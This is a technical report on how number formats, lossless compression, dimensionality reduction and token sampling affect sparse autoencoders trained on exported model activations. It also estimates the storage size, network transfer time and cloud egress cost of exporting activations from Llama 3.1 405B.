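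Plain int4 did worse than a new seed at all three sites, and much worse on the larger model. Standardizing each channel raised the figure for GPT-2 from 16% to 38% without enlarging the file. The rotation multiplies the standardized vector by a fixed random matrix, which spreads any remaining large value over all channels. It made no detectable difference at 4 bits, so Yeung recommends leaving it out.

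Running the model in bf16 affected the SAEs more than storing its activations in 8 bits did. When Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16 and stored the activations in fp32, the SAEs recovered 50 to 51% of the latents, compared with 52 to 54% for rotated int8 copies of the activations from the fp32 run. The gap almost disappeared with three times as much training.

Longer training also brought fp16 and rotated int4 closer together. With ten times as many examples, two fp32 SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents instead of 23%. The figure was 51% for fp16 and 46% for rotated int4, so the gap between them shrank from 23 percentage points to 4. Plain int4 stayed at about 16% and fell further behind, because more training can't recover information that the file no longer contains.

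A smaller format also leaves room for more tokens. Yeung compared 20 million tokens in fp16 with 79 million in standardized int4, which took up the same space, and the two resulting SAEs matched an independent fp32 SAE equally well. This fits the results of Koriagin and colleagues, who found that a dictionary of about 12,000 latents needs 15 to 31 million different activations by their measure, so the fp16 cache already had enough.

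The smaller files hardly sped up training. On one A100 GPU, the fastest run with standardized int4 was at most 1.09 times as fast as the fastest run with fp32. Training with int4 was slower than with fp32 when the CPU decoded the files instead of the GPU.

### Why a tiny change costs 30 points

The 59% for fp16 on GPT-2 looks alarming because fp16 changes each vector by only about 0.02%, so Yeung tried even smaller changes. One test altered 15,335 of the cache's 15 billion values, about one in a million, each by the smallest step that fp32 allows. The retrained SAE recovered only 70.5% of the latents. When Yeung altered just 77 values, it recovered 69.9%.

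The explanation lies in how an SAE trains. Each update depends on the weights that all earlier updates have produced, so a tiny difference at the start has thousands of steps in which to grow. Yeung tested this by changing a single batch of activations by one part in ten million at different points in a run of 8,000 steps. A change in the first batch left 64.7% of latents recovered, close to the 66% for the same change in every batch. A change at step 4,000 left 99.9%, and one at step 6,000 left 100%. In this run, the SAE settled most of its latents early, and a small push at the start was enough to send some of them elsewhere. (The evidence comes from one seed, and the first batch also sets some of the SAE's starting values.)

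Most of the loss under fp16 is therefore not specific to fp16. A change 100 million times smaller causes a loss of 29.5 points, three quarters of the loss under fp16 with the same seed. Yeung warns against subtracting one number from the other, because the two effects may not be additive. A recovery rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for a new seed at the same site.

Many of the lost latents have shifted rather than disappeared. If a correlation of 0.7 is enough to count as a match, the recovery rate after the one-in-a-million change rises from 70.5% to 89.8%. Latents that appear with every seed are also much more likely to survive. Of the 774 GPT-2 latents that appeared with all three fp32 seeds, 96% survived in fp16, 94% in rotated int8, 89% in rotated int4 and 59% in plain int4.

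### Why reconstruction error hides the damage

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unexplained share was 13.55% for fp16, 13.59% for rotated int4 and 13.55% for a new seed, even though the new seed changed more than three quarters of the latents. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so reconstruction error shows little about which dictionary training has found. The error rose to 19.7% for plain int4, so researchers can use it to reject a bad format, but not to rank the formats that work.

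Massive activations make the measure even less sensitive. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance in all the others. Similarly, in the four-channel example, plain int4 rounds three of the four values to zero, but the error's length is 2.9, only 0.4% of the vector's length of 703.

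### When a fixed SAE is the better test

In a second test, Yeung ran the compressed activations through an SAE already trained on fp32 data. If its latents respond as they did to the originals, the format has preserved what that SAE detects. On GPT-2, the average correlation between the old and new responses was 0.99997 for fp16, 0.999 for rotated int8, 0.985 for standardized int4 and 0.84 for plain int4. At layer 16 of Pythia, the correlation for plain int4 was only 0.16.

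This test is much more lenient than retraining because the SAE can't drift to a different set of latents. It ranked the formats in nearly the same order, but so did the distance between the original and compressed vectors, which can be measured without an SAE. The test's scores don't predict how many latents retraining will recover. Rotated int8 scored 0.999 at all three sites, but the recovery rates for the same seed were 54%, 43% and 38%.

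The right test depends on what the researcher will do with the export. The fixed-SAE test is right for running a finished SAE over stored activations, and even int4 can pass it. Training a new SAE calls for the retraining test, with a new seed as the baseline. A probe can be tested directly. In Yeung's experiments, rotated int4 changed the accuracy of two text classifiers by at most about 0.1 percentage points, while plain int4 lowered it by about 6 points.

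### How far the results reach

Both models in the study are small, and the longest training run used 328 million examples, less than a tenth of the 4 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their smallest dictionaries. The tests covered only the residual stream, not the MLP inputs and outputs that a CLT needs. They also excluded any latent active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so the study has no results for the rare latents that large exports mainly exist to find.

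The ranking of formats holds only for TopK SAEs. Yeung also tried JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold. Lieberum and colleagues used this type for Gemma Scope. On GPT-2, the recovery rates were 26% for fp16, 25% for rotated int8 and 26% for rotated int4, compared with 24% for a new seed. This could mean that 4 bits are as good as 16 for JumpReLU SAEs, or that their training varies too much for the test to detect a difference.

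The study also left out fp8 and formats that share a scale factor among small blocks of values. The nearest evidence comes from running models in these formats. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7% of its average benchmark score with weights and activations in int8, and 99.6% in fp8. It kept about 95% in NVFP4, a 4-bit format with one scale factor for every 16 values.

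Compared with int8, fp8 has the advantage that its rounding error depends on each value's own size, so a large channel doesn't wipe out its neighbours. But fp8 stores only three binary digits of precision, so the error is typically around 2.5%, several times that of standardized int8. Some models already compute partly in fp8, and *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) names DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 as examples. When a matrix multiplication receives a vector in fp8, a researcher can store that fp8 vector exactly using one byte per value plus the scale factors.

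### The int8 files in CLT-Forge

Draye and colleagues store one scale factor per layer with each chunk of data instead of one per token, so the largest value of any token in any channel sets the step for the whole layer. This takes up hardly any extra space and makes decoding simple, but massive activations enlarge the step for every value in the layer. They report a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

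In Yeung's GPT-2 experiment, plain int8 with one scale factor per token had an error of 2.7%, and rotated int8 had 0.55%. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 12.5% from Draye and colleagues, because the models and sites differ and Draye and colleagues don't define their measure. If they also divided the length of the error by the length of the vector, 12.5% suggests outliers. Rounding produces an average error of about 0.29 steps, so the step would be 0.43 times the typical value, and the largest value would be about 55 times the typical one. Without outliers, the largest value would be about six times the typical one, and the error would be little more than 1%.

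It is hard to tell how much the error degrades the finished CLT. Draye and colleagues compare their CLTs with those of other groups and find similar quality, with 70 to 80% of the variance explained. The error therefore didn't cause a complete failure, but a CLT trained on 16-bit data might have learned different latents, which explained variance doesn't measure. Anyone who adopts the scheme for a wider model could standardize the channels first, which would take almost no extra space.

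### What rounding to zero removes

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied what language models lose when they run on quantized activations. They describe the danger with the crest factor, the largest value in a vector divided by its typical (root-mean-square) value. As long as few values round to zero, the relative error is roughly

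crest factor ÷ (q × √12)

After a rotation, the vectors in their models had crest factors between 3.5 and 3.9 (apart from one that the software could rotate only in blocks), which gives an error of about 0.8% in int8 and 15% in int4. Without rotation, the inputs to the MLP blocks had crest factors between 7.5 and 21.6, so plain int8 would have an error of 2 to 5%. The vectors inside the MLP had the highest crest factors, up to 47, and between 93 and 98% of their values rounded to zero in plain int4.

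Rounding small values to zero does more harm than random noise of the same size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the residual stream at a single block and tested whether models could still copy a pattern from earlier in the text. The models kept 0.1% of their accuracy with plain 3-bit quantization, 68% with random noise of equal size, and 98% with 3-bit quantization after a rotation. Random errors partly cancel out when later layers add up many channels, but rounding to zero always shrinks values, so it weakens every pattern made up of many small values.

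The loss also falls unevenly on what the model knows. Sathyanarayanan and Xu asked four models 2,000 factual questions before and after rotated 4-bit quantization. Each model lost the answers to 43 to 51% of the questions that only it could answer, while three of the models lost only 6 to 9% of the answers that all four knew. Random noise caused similar damage, so rare knowledge seems fragile in general.

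These experiments changed the activations that the model used, usually at every layer, whereas an export changes only the copy on disk and the model keeps working normally. But an SAE can learn only from that copy, and if rare facts depend on small values, a coarse format could remove the latents that a researcher wanted billions of tokens to find.

### 16, 8 and 4 bits for Llama 3.1 405B

| What the export contains | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
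|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 300 million tokens | 9.8 TB | 4.9 TB | 2.5 TB |
| One site, 8 billion tokens | 262 TB | 131 TB | 66 TB |
| MLP input and output at every layer, 300 million tokens | 2.48 PB | 1.24 PB | 0.62 PB |
| Residual stream at every layer, 8 billion tokens | 33.0 PB | 16.5 PB | 8.3 PB |
| MLP input and output at every layer, 8 billion tokens | 66.1 PB | 33.0 PB | 16.5 PB |
| Three sites at every layer, 8 billion tokens | 99.1 PB | 49.5 PB | 24.8 PB |

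One 4-byte scale factor per vector adds only 0.05% to the int4 sizes, because the vectors are so long.

No known study has trained SAEs on 8-bit or 4-bit activations from a model with a width near 16,384, or even Kimi K2's 7,168. The widest model in Yeung's tests has a width of 2,048. Width alone should not cause much trouble. If the standardized values follow a bell curve, the largest of 16,384 values is about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.4 for the largest of GPT-2's 768, so the int4 step would be about a fifth coarser. The greater risk is that very large models have outliers that standardizing doesn't remove.

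Llama 3.1 405B runs well with 8-bit activations. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) tested the Llama 3.1 models, including the 405B, with 8-bit weights and activations, and they kept about 99% of their benchmark scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that such scores can miss errors. When Meta first ran the 405B model in fp8, it scored well on benchmarks but occasionally produced corrupted answers. Unusual tokens such as dates had very large activations, which led to extreme scale factors and rounded many other values to zero. Meta solved this by limiting the scale factors, using a separate one for each token's vector, and leaving the first and last layers in higher precision.

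For a model that runs in bf16, storing bf16 is lossless and the safe default. Standardized int8 is a reasonable choice when space is short, since its error is smaller than the differences between two 16-bit runs of a model. Standardized int4 needs testing on the model in question. Yeung's method for this test takes four SAE training runs plus one for each format. A sample of 20 million tokens from one site of Llama 3.1 405B takes up only 655 GB in bf16. The researcher can make the int8 and int4 versions from that sample and choose a format before the company sends the rest.

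## What else shrinks the data?

The number format sets how many bits each value takes up. A company can shrink the files further with lossless compression, which the researcher can reverse exactly. It can also drop some dimensions of each vector, drop some of the tokens, or keep only the active latents of an existing SAE.

### Lossless compression

A lossless compressor gives short codes to common patterns and long codes to rare ones, so it saves space only where some patterns are much more common than others. In a bf16 file, it saves space on the exponents, because most values in a vector have similar sizes and use only a few of the 256 possible exponents. The seven bits of the significand (mantissa) are close to random, because a value is about as likely to be 1.30 as 1.31.

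In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated how far lossless compression can shrink bf16 values that follow a bell curve. The exponent needs 2.5 bits on average instead of 8, but the sign and significand still need 7.9 of their 8 bits. The total is about 10.5 bits per value instead of 16, so no lossless method can shrink such data by more than a factor of 1.53.

Measurements on real models are slightly worse. In Nemotron-H-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues found that exponents needed up to 3.9 bits, but only 0.6 bits at a site where 93% of the values were exactly zero. For the keys and values, the vectors that attention blocks keep for earlier tokens, *SplitZip* (2026) reports 2.9 to 3.6 bits per exponent across several model families. *LoomKV* (2026) reports that the low byte of each number in these vectors, which contains the significand and the last bit of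 the exponent, needs 7.97 of its 8 bits. *LEXI* (2026) likewise found no room for savings in the significands of a small model.

With 8 bits for the sign and significand and 2.9 to 3.9 bits for the exponent, the best possible compression ratio is between about 1.3 and 1.5. *SplitZip* gets close with a simple scheme that replaces the 16 most common exponents with 4-bit codes and stores the exceptions separately. Each value with a common exponent then takes 12 bits, so a Llama 3.1 405B vector shrinks from 32,768 bytes to about 24,600. The files that Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking were 1.3 times smaller than uncompressed 16-bit vectors, which also fits this range.

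Lossless compression saves proportionally less on fp32 data because each value has 23 significand bits, which usually compress poorly. For text embeddings stored in fp32, *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) puts the limit of ordinary lossless methods at a compression ratio of about 1.33. If the fp32 file contains bf16 values padded with zeros, a compressor can remove the padding and shrink the file by more than half.

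Some published ratios are higher because the data contains many zeros. *PlaneZip* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compressed the activations that models save during training to compute weight updates. In each block of 64 bf16 values, the method puts all the first bits together, then all the second bits, and so on. Neighbouring values often share the high bits of their exponents, so this produces long runs of identical bits, which take little space to store.

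On average, the activations of four image models and GPT-2 shrank by a factor of 1.71 in bf16 and 1.39 in fp32. The outputs of ReLU functions, which turn negative values into zeros, shrank by a factor of 3.21, but those of linear layers and normalisation steps shrank by only 1.32 and 1.31. The vectors in a typical export resemble the linear and normalisation outputs, so 1.3 is a better estimate than 1.71.

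Yeung tested zstd, a widely used general-purpose compressor, on part of the GPT-2 cache.

| Format | Bytes per token | After zstd | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 1,419 | 1.08 |
| int8, plain | 772 | 511 | 1.51 |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 709 | 1.09 |
| int4, plain | 388 | 146 | 2.65 |
| int4, standardized | 388 | 304 | 1.28 |

The ratio for fp16 is low partly because the format has only five exponent bits and ten nearly random significand bits. It is also low because zstd works on whole bytes, and the exponent shares its byte with the sign and part of the significand. Rearranging the file before compression can help. According to *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates*, a program called ZipNN shrank bf16 model weights by 33% by separating the exponents from the significands before running zstd.

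Plain int8 compresses well because its coarse steps round most values to a few levels near zero. Plain int4 takes only 146 bytes per token because it rounds most values to exactly zero, which destroys information. Standardized int4 avoids this problem and takes 304 bytes per token, still a fifth the size of uncompressed fp16.

### Fewer dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The file stores only each vector's coordinates along the first k directions. Random projection multiplies all vectors by the same random matrix, which reduces each one to k values and roughly preserves the distances between them.

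Yeung used PCA and random projection to reduce GPT-2's 768 dimensions to 256. SAEs retrained on the PCA version recovered 7.8% of the original latents, and those retrained on the random projection recovered 2.8%. Retraining on the original activations with only the random seed changed recovered 23%. Standardized int4 recovered 38% and took up less space, at 388 bytes per token compared with 512 for either reduced version.

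PCA changed the vectors less than plain int4 did, but the SAE recovered only half as many latents, so the size of the error doesn't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that PCA removes the same directions from every token. If a latent lies mostly in those directions, the SAE can't learn it, however long it trains. Rare latents are especially likely to be lost, because they add little to the total variation that PCA is designed to keep.

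The share of variance is a poor guide to how many dimensions to keep. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. For Qwen2.5 7B, keeping 99% of the variance would require only one dimension out of 3,584.

PCA may work better at some sites than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B have a low effective rank, meaning relatively few directions contain most of the variation. Yeung tested only the residual stream, so it is unclear whether PCA would degrade SAEs less on attention outputs.

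Probes and steering vectors tolerate PCA better than SAEs do. In Yeung's tests, PCA lowered a sentiment probe's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the normal variation between samples, and a news-topic probe's accuracy by 1.6 points, which exceeded that variation. The probes learned quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the originals (1 would mean identical), so PCA is a poor choice for interpreting a probe's direction. Steering vectors hardly changed, with similarities above 0.999, although their effects on the model failed Yeung's test in 51 of 400 resamples on one task. But probes and steering vectors need so few activations that there is little reason to compress the data.

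*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that keeps only every sixth step of image generation and only some token positions. A fixed matrix then reduces each vector to 1,024 values. The researchers trained SAEs on the differences between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and used the SAEs to steer the image model FLUX.1 Dev. The share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as harmful fell from 24.7% to 11.5%. However, steering needs only a few directions that work, while a general dictionary should be as complete as possible.

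### Fewer tokens

Leaving out a token removes its vectors at every site from the export. Since neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, a company could run the model over whole documents but save only one position in ten, chosen at random. An export of the same size would then cover ten times as many documents, but the model would have to process ten times as much text for each saved vector.

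Cutting documents short before running the model on them also saves computation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a dataset of the first 256 tokens of about two million long Wikipedia articles, roughly 500 million English tokens in total. An SAE trained on this dataset gets no activations from later in the articles, and these may contain information that earlier ones lack. Lieberum and colleagues note that language models tend to predict text better further into a sequence. Sampling activations from random positions across the whole document avoids this problem.

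No known study has directly tested how sampling positions affects a dictionary. The closest evidence is Yeung's comparison of SAEs trained on repeated and fresh text. One group was trained on 20 million tokens about five times, and the other on 98.5 million tokens once. SAEs with different seeds shared 33.3% of their latents in the first group and 33.4% in the second, so training on five times as many distinct tokens did not make the dictionaries more consistent.

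Extra tokens made no difference in Yeung's comparison of equal-sized files either. Standardized int4 fits more tokens than fp16 into the same space, but both recovered 32.6% of latents. Plain int4 recovered only 15.9%, so the test could detect a bad format. A researcher may as well use standardized int4 to make the file smaller rather than to store more text, although extra text could still help with the rare latents that Yeung's tests left out.

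Reading a latent's activity word by word still takes a small separate set of complete documents, because sampling removes most of the neighbouring tokens.

Dropping special tokens saves very little space, only 0.1% with one start marker per 1,024 tokens. The better reason to drop them is that their vectors often have extremely large norms. *Qwen-Scope* discards vectors with extreme norms for the same reason when training its SAEs, but does not give the cutoff.

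Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on the Qwen models, and each removed only about 0.8% of the activations at the early and middle layters tested. The usual error measure understated the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 92 to 220 without the filter and about 1.03 with it. Discarding these tokens therefore saves almost no space, but it makes the remaining data easier to evaluate. Researchers studying massive activations would need to keep these tokens.

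Removing duplicates saves space if many texts begin the same way. In the models considered here, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so two texts produce the same vectors until they first differ. If every chat begins with the same 500 tokens of instructions and continues for another 1,500, storing the instructions once saves almost a quarter of the space. A sentence that appears in the middle of two different documents produces different vectors in each, so both sets must be stored. Clean text may contain few exact duplicates. When Yeung added about 78 million tokens of web text to the GPT-2 cache, only 19 rows were exact copies of earlier ones.

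### Sending only the active latents

A company that has already trained an SAE can send a sparse code instead of each vector: a list of the active latents and how strongly each one is active. In the largest dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues, which have 2²⁰ (about a million) latents, a 20-bit number is enough to identify each latent. With 100 active latents and 16 bits for each strength, one token takes

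100 × (20 + 16) bits = 3,600 bits = 450 bytes

This is 73 times smaller than the 32,768-byte vector from Llama 3.1 405B. One hundred active latents per token is realistic, since the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* allow either 50 or 100. The size of the code doesn't depend on the model's width, so the saving is only a factor of 32 for Kimi K2, which has narrower vectors. The researcher also needs the SAE's decoder to turn the codes back into vectors. For a million latents and a width of 16,384, the decoder is 34 GB in bf16, but the company has to send it only once.

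The rebuilt vectors lack whatever the SAE failed to capture. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, although they did better than PCA with 64 coordinates. The rebuilt vectors are combinations of directions from the old dictionary, so a new SAE trained on them could at best rediscover those directions. Even a larger dictionary would not find rarer concepts that the old one missed. The company could also send the difference between each original vector and its reconstruction, but that difference also has 16,384 values.

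Sparse codes also depend on the training run that produced the dictionary. Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 SAE latents whose removal most damaged GPT-2's predictions. On average, 47 of them had no match in an SAE trained with another seed.

Within these limits, the codes are useful for finding texts that activate a given latent or comparing how often latents appear in different kinds of text. For one site of Llama 3.1 405B, a search set of 100 million tokens, the size Anthropic uses, would take 45 GB as sparse codes instead of 3.3 TB. Codes sent without the decoder also don't reveal the model's width, which a company may want to keep private.

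### How small could the export for Llama 3.1 405B be?

Savings in the bits per value, the number of tokens and the number of sites multiply together. The table combines the compression ratios above with two token budgets. The smaller budget, 320 million tokens, is the upper end of the range that Koriagin and colleagues found for a dictionary of 128,000 latents.

| Storage method | Bytes per vector | One site, 8 billion tokens | One site, 320 million tokens | Every layer, 320 million tokens |
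|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 32,768 | 262 TB | 10.5 TB | 1.32 PB |
| bf16 with lossless compression (1.3) | 25,200 | 202 TB | 8.1 TB | 1.02 PB |
| Rotated int8 with zstd (1.09) | 15,000 | 120 TB | 4.8 TB | 606 TB |
| Standardized int4 with zstd (1.28) | 6,400 | 51 TB | 2.0 TB | 258 TB |
| Sparse codes, 100 latents | 450 | 3.6 TB | 0.14 TB | 18 TB |

For training a new SAE, the best case is standardized int4 with zstd. Together with the smaller token budget, it shrinks the residual stream across all 126 layers from 33.0 PB to 258 TB, a factor of 4 × 1.28 × 25 = 128. Exporting only four layers would reduce the total to 8.2 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

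Other savings overlap. The factor of 1.3 for bf16 comes from its exponents, which int4 doesn't have, so the two savings can't be multiplied. Storing one position in ten is a way to choose the 320 million tokens and doesn't reduce their number further. Sparse codes replace the vectors entirely, so they can be combined only with storing fewer tokens or fewer sites. PCA could in principle be combined with int4, but the estimate leaves it out because it did poorly on GPT-2.

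The lossless bf16 row has the strongest support, because the compression can't affect the SAE and the ratio is close to Goodfire's for a trillion-parameter model. The int4 row relies on results from much smaller models. Yeung retrained SAEs on 4-bit data from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the zstd ratios only on GPT-2. The budget of 320 million tokens comes from work on Llama 3.1 8B.

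The losses from int4 and a smaller token budget could also add up, but the two savings have worked together at least once, on GPT-2, which has less than a thousandth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. Yeung's GPT-2 cache already held about as few tokens as Koriagin and colleagues' results allow, and standardized int4 still did less damage there than changing the random seed did.

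## How long would the transfer take, and what would the network charge?

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B at every layer takes up 33 PB for 8 billion tokens in bf16, and 258 TB in the smallest version that might still train a good SAE. How long either takes to move depends on the speed of the link and on how much of that speed the transfer gets:

transfer time = bytes × 8 ÷ (link speed × share of it achieved)

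| Size | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 TB (one site of Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.4 days | 5.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 1 PB | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 33 PB (residual stream, every layer) | 306 days | 31 days | 7.6 days |
| 110 PB (all of Gemma Scope 2) | 2.8 years | 102 days | 25 days |

The table assumes the transfer uses the link's full bandwidth throughout. The compressed 258 TB version would take almost exactly as long as the transfer in the first row.

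### What share of a link do real transfers reach?

In 2022, three US national laboratories copied 8.18 PB of climate simulations, about a quarter the size of the 33 PB export. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes the transfer from Lawrence Livermore in California to Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The title gives the size in binary units. All three laboratories had connections of at least 100 Gbit/s to a research network built for large transfers.

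The transfer took 77 days. Data left Livermore at an average of 9.8 Gbit/s, about 10% of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link. The limit was Livermore's file system, not the network. It could read only about 1.5 GiB per second (13 Gbit/s), so a single copy would have taken at least 58 days on any network.

Transfers between Argonne and Oak Ridge, which had faster storage, were much faster. Two transfers usually ran at once, and together they averaged roughly 30 to 60 Gbit/s, depending on direction and file type. The highest speed was about 64 Gbit/s. For planning, 30% of a 100 Gbit/s link is a reasonable guess if both ends have fast storage, and 10% if one end doesn't.

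| Share of a 100 Gbit/s link | 262 TB | 1 PB | 33 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 days | 9.3 days | 306 days |
| 30% | 19 hours | 3.1 days | 102 days |
| 60% | 10 hours | 37 hours | 51 days |

Because Livermore was so slow, the team copied most files from there to Argonne and then from Argonne to Oak Ridge. Sending both copies from Livermore would have taken at least 116 days. An AI company exporting to several universities could likewise send the data to one of them, which would then pass it on to the others.

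Large transfers also need software that recovers from errors automatically. Lacinski and colleagues split the job into more than 4,000 separate transfers and recorded 4,086 faults, most of them in a small number of transfers. The software compared checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) at both ends and resent any file that arrived damaged. People still had to fix some problems, such as files the software had no permission to read.

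An activation export should be easier in one respect, because it can use fewer, larger files. The climate collection had 29 million files averaging 283 MB, and scanning one enormous directory used up all the memory on a computer at Livermore. If a company writes files of 10 to 20 GiB, as the Gemma Scope team did, 33 PB fits into 1.5 to 3 million files.

### Can the link keep up with the model?

A company could avoid storing the export by sending the vectors as the model produces them. This works only if the link can carry the vectors at least as fast as they are recorded. In Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking, each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second and so produced 1.6 Gbit/s of vectors from one layer.

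| Layers recorded from Kimi K2 | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s |
| 4 | 6.4 Gbit/s | 64 Gbit/s |
| 61 | 98 Gbit/s | 979 Gbit/s |

The last two rows assume that recording more layers doesn't slow the model down.

Suppose a 100 Gbit/s link delivers 30 Gbit/s in practice. Ten machines recording one layer would need about half of that, so the company could send the vectors for 8 billion tokens during the 16-hour harvest and would need disk space only as a buffer. If the same machines recorded all 61 layers, the harvest would still take 16 hours, but the link would need almost 22 days to carry the 7.0 PB. About 97% of the data would still be on the company's disks when the harvest ended.

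The company could also use fewer machines. A single machine recording 18 layers produces about 29 Gbit/s, which the link can only just carry, but it takes 6.6 days to process 8 billion tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the same 30 Gbit/s can carry activations from one site at 114,000 tokens per second, or the residual stream at every layer at about 900 tokens per second. Transferring every layer for 8 billion tokens therefore takes the 102 days shown above, even if the model processes tokens faster than that.

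### Can the link keep up with SAE training?

At the other end, the link has to supply vectors as fast as the SAE uses them, unless the researcher stores them first. The Gemma Scope team needed more than 1 GiB per second for one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, and a training run that Lieberum and colleagues describe shows why: eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips processed a batch in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 latents. Each batch had 4,096 vectors. If this example is for the 9B model, the SAE used

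4,096 × 3,584 values × 4 bytes ÷ 0.045 s = 1.30 GB per second = 1.22 GiB per second

This agrees with the reported requirement and equals 10.4 Gbit/s, slightly more than a 10 Gbit/s link can carry. At this speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

If ten SAEs for the same site had each read the vectors from disk separately, the disks would have had to supply 13 GB per second. The team's shared servers avoided this by reading the data once for all of them:

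1. Each server reads its own section of the recording for one site and keeps a number of batches in memory.
2. The training jobs request batches from the servers, so one read from disk can supply many jobs.
3. The server keeps reading new batches and replaces the oldest ones.
4. If a job falls behind or crashes, the servers can go through the recording again and supply the batches it missed.

The jobs therefore didn't all see the same data in the same order, which Lieberum and colleagues considered an acceptable price for the speed.

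In an export, these servers should be at the researcher's end of the link, so that each vector crosses the long-distance network once and the servers copy it to the training jobs over the local network. If every job fetched its own data from the company, training ten SAEs would mean ten times the traffic and, on a commercial cloud, almost ten times the bill. But the last step in the list requires a stored copy, so a researcher who had deleted the vectors after use would have to ask the company to send them again.

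Training an SAE on a wider model doesn't require a faster link, because doubling the width doubles the bytes in a batch but also roughly doubles the computation, so the data rate stays about the same. Llama 3.1 405B activations in bf16 would need 5.2 Gbit/s on the same eight chips, half the rate for Gemma Scope's fp32 data, and 8 billion tokens would take 4.7 days. Hardware ten times as fast would need 52 Gbit/s. A dictionary with a million latents takes eight times as much computation per vector, so it would need an eighth of the link speed.

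### What do cloud providers charge?

Commercial clouds usually charge nothing for incoming data but charge by the gigabyte for data that leaves their network (egress). Each cent per gigabyte adds $10,000 per petabyte.

The table shows list prices for data sent from North America over the internet. The Azure prices come from Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* and the Google prices from Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*. For Amazon Web Services (AWS), Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) lists the rates as of June 2026.

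| Price per GB, by monthly volume | First 10 TB | 10 to 50 TB | 50 to 150 TB | Above 150 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $0.09 | $0.085 | $0.07 | $0.05 |
| Azure, over Microsoft's network | $0.087 | $0.083 | $0.07 | $0.05 |
| Azure, over other companies' networks | $0.08 | $0.065 | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Google Premium, to North America | $0.11 to $0.12 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Google Standard | $0.085 | $0.065 | $0.065 | $0.045 |

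(Google charges per GiB, which is 7% more than a GB, and its volume limits are also in binary units. All five options include a small free amount.)

Each rate applies only to the data within its range, as with income tax brackets. For 262 TB sent in one month over Microsoft's network, the first 150 TB costs about $11,200 and the remaining 112 TB costs $5,600.

| Total price | 262 TB | 1 PB | 33 PB |
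|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $16,100 | $50,400 | $1.54 million |
| Azure, over Microsoft's network | $16,800 | $53,700 | $1.66 million |
| Azure, over other companies' networks | $13,900 | $43,400 | $1.32 million |
| Google Premium, to North America | $19,800 | $74,800 | $2.46 million |
| Google Standard | $14,200 | $45,200 | $1.39 million |

The AWS row uses binary gigabytes, as Amazon does in its billing examples. The last two columns extend the lowest published rate, but few customers would pay exactly these amounts. On its *Amazon S3* pricing page, AWS asks anyone who sends more than 500 TB a month to contact the company, and Microsoft and Google (for its Standard service) have similar thresholds. A large customer can presumably negotiate a lower price.

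Other clouds charge far less. DigitalOcean's *Understanding AWS's Egress Costs*, a comparison by a smaller competitor, lists the company's own price as $0.01 per GiB beyond a monthly allowance. At that rate, transferring 33 PB would cost about $308,000.

### How much does compression save?

The next table shows what several exports of Llama 3.1 405B would cost at the rates for Microsoft's own network, with the lowest rate extended beyond 500 TB. The compressed columns use the earlier estimated ratios of 1.3 for lossless compression of bf16 and a little over 5 for standardized int4 with zstd.

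| Export | Size in bf16 | bf16 | bf16, lossless compression | int4 with zstd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 8 billion tokens | 262 TB | $16,800 | $13,800 | $4,300 |
| Residual stream at every layer, 320 million tokens | 1.32 PB | $69,700 | $54,500 | $16,600 |
| MLP input and output at every layer, 300 million tokens | 2.48 PB | $128,000 | $99,000 | $27,900 |
| Residual stream at every layer, 8 billion tokens | 33.0 PB | $1.66 million | $1.27 million | $326,000 |
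| Three sites at every layer, 8 billion tokens | 99.1 PB | $4.96 million | $3.81 million | $971,000 |

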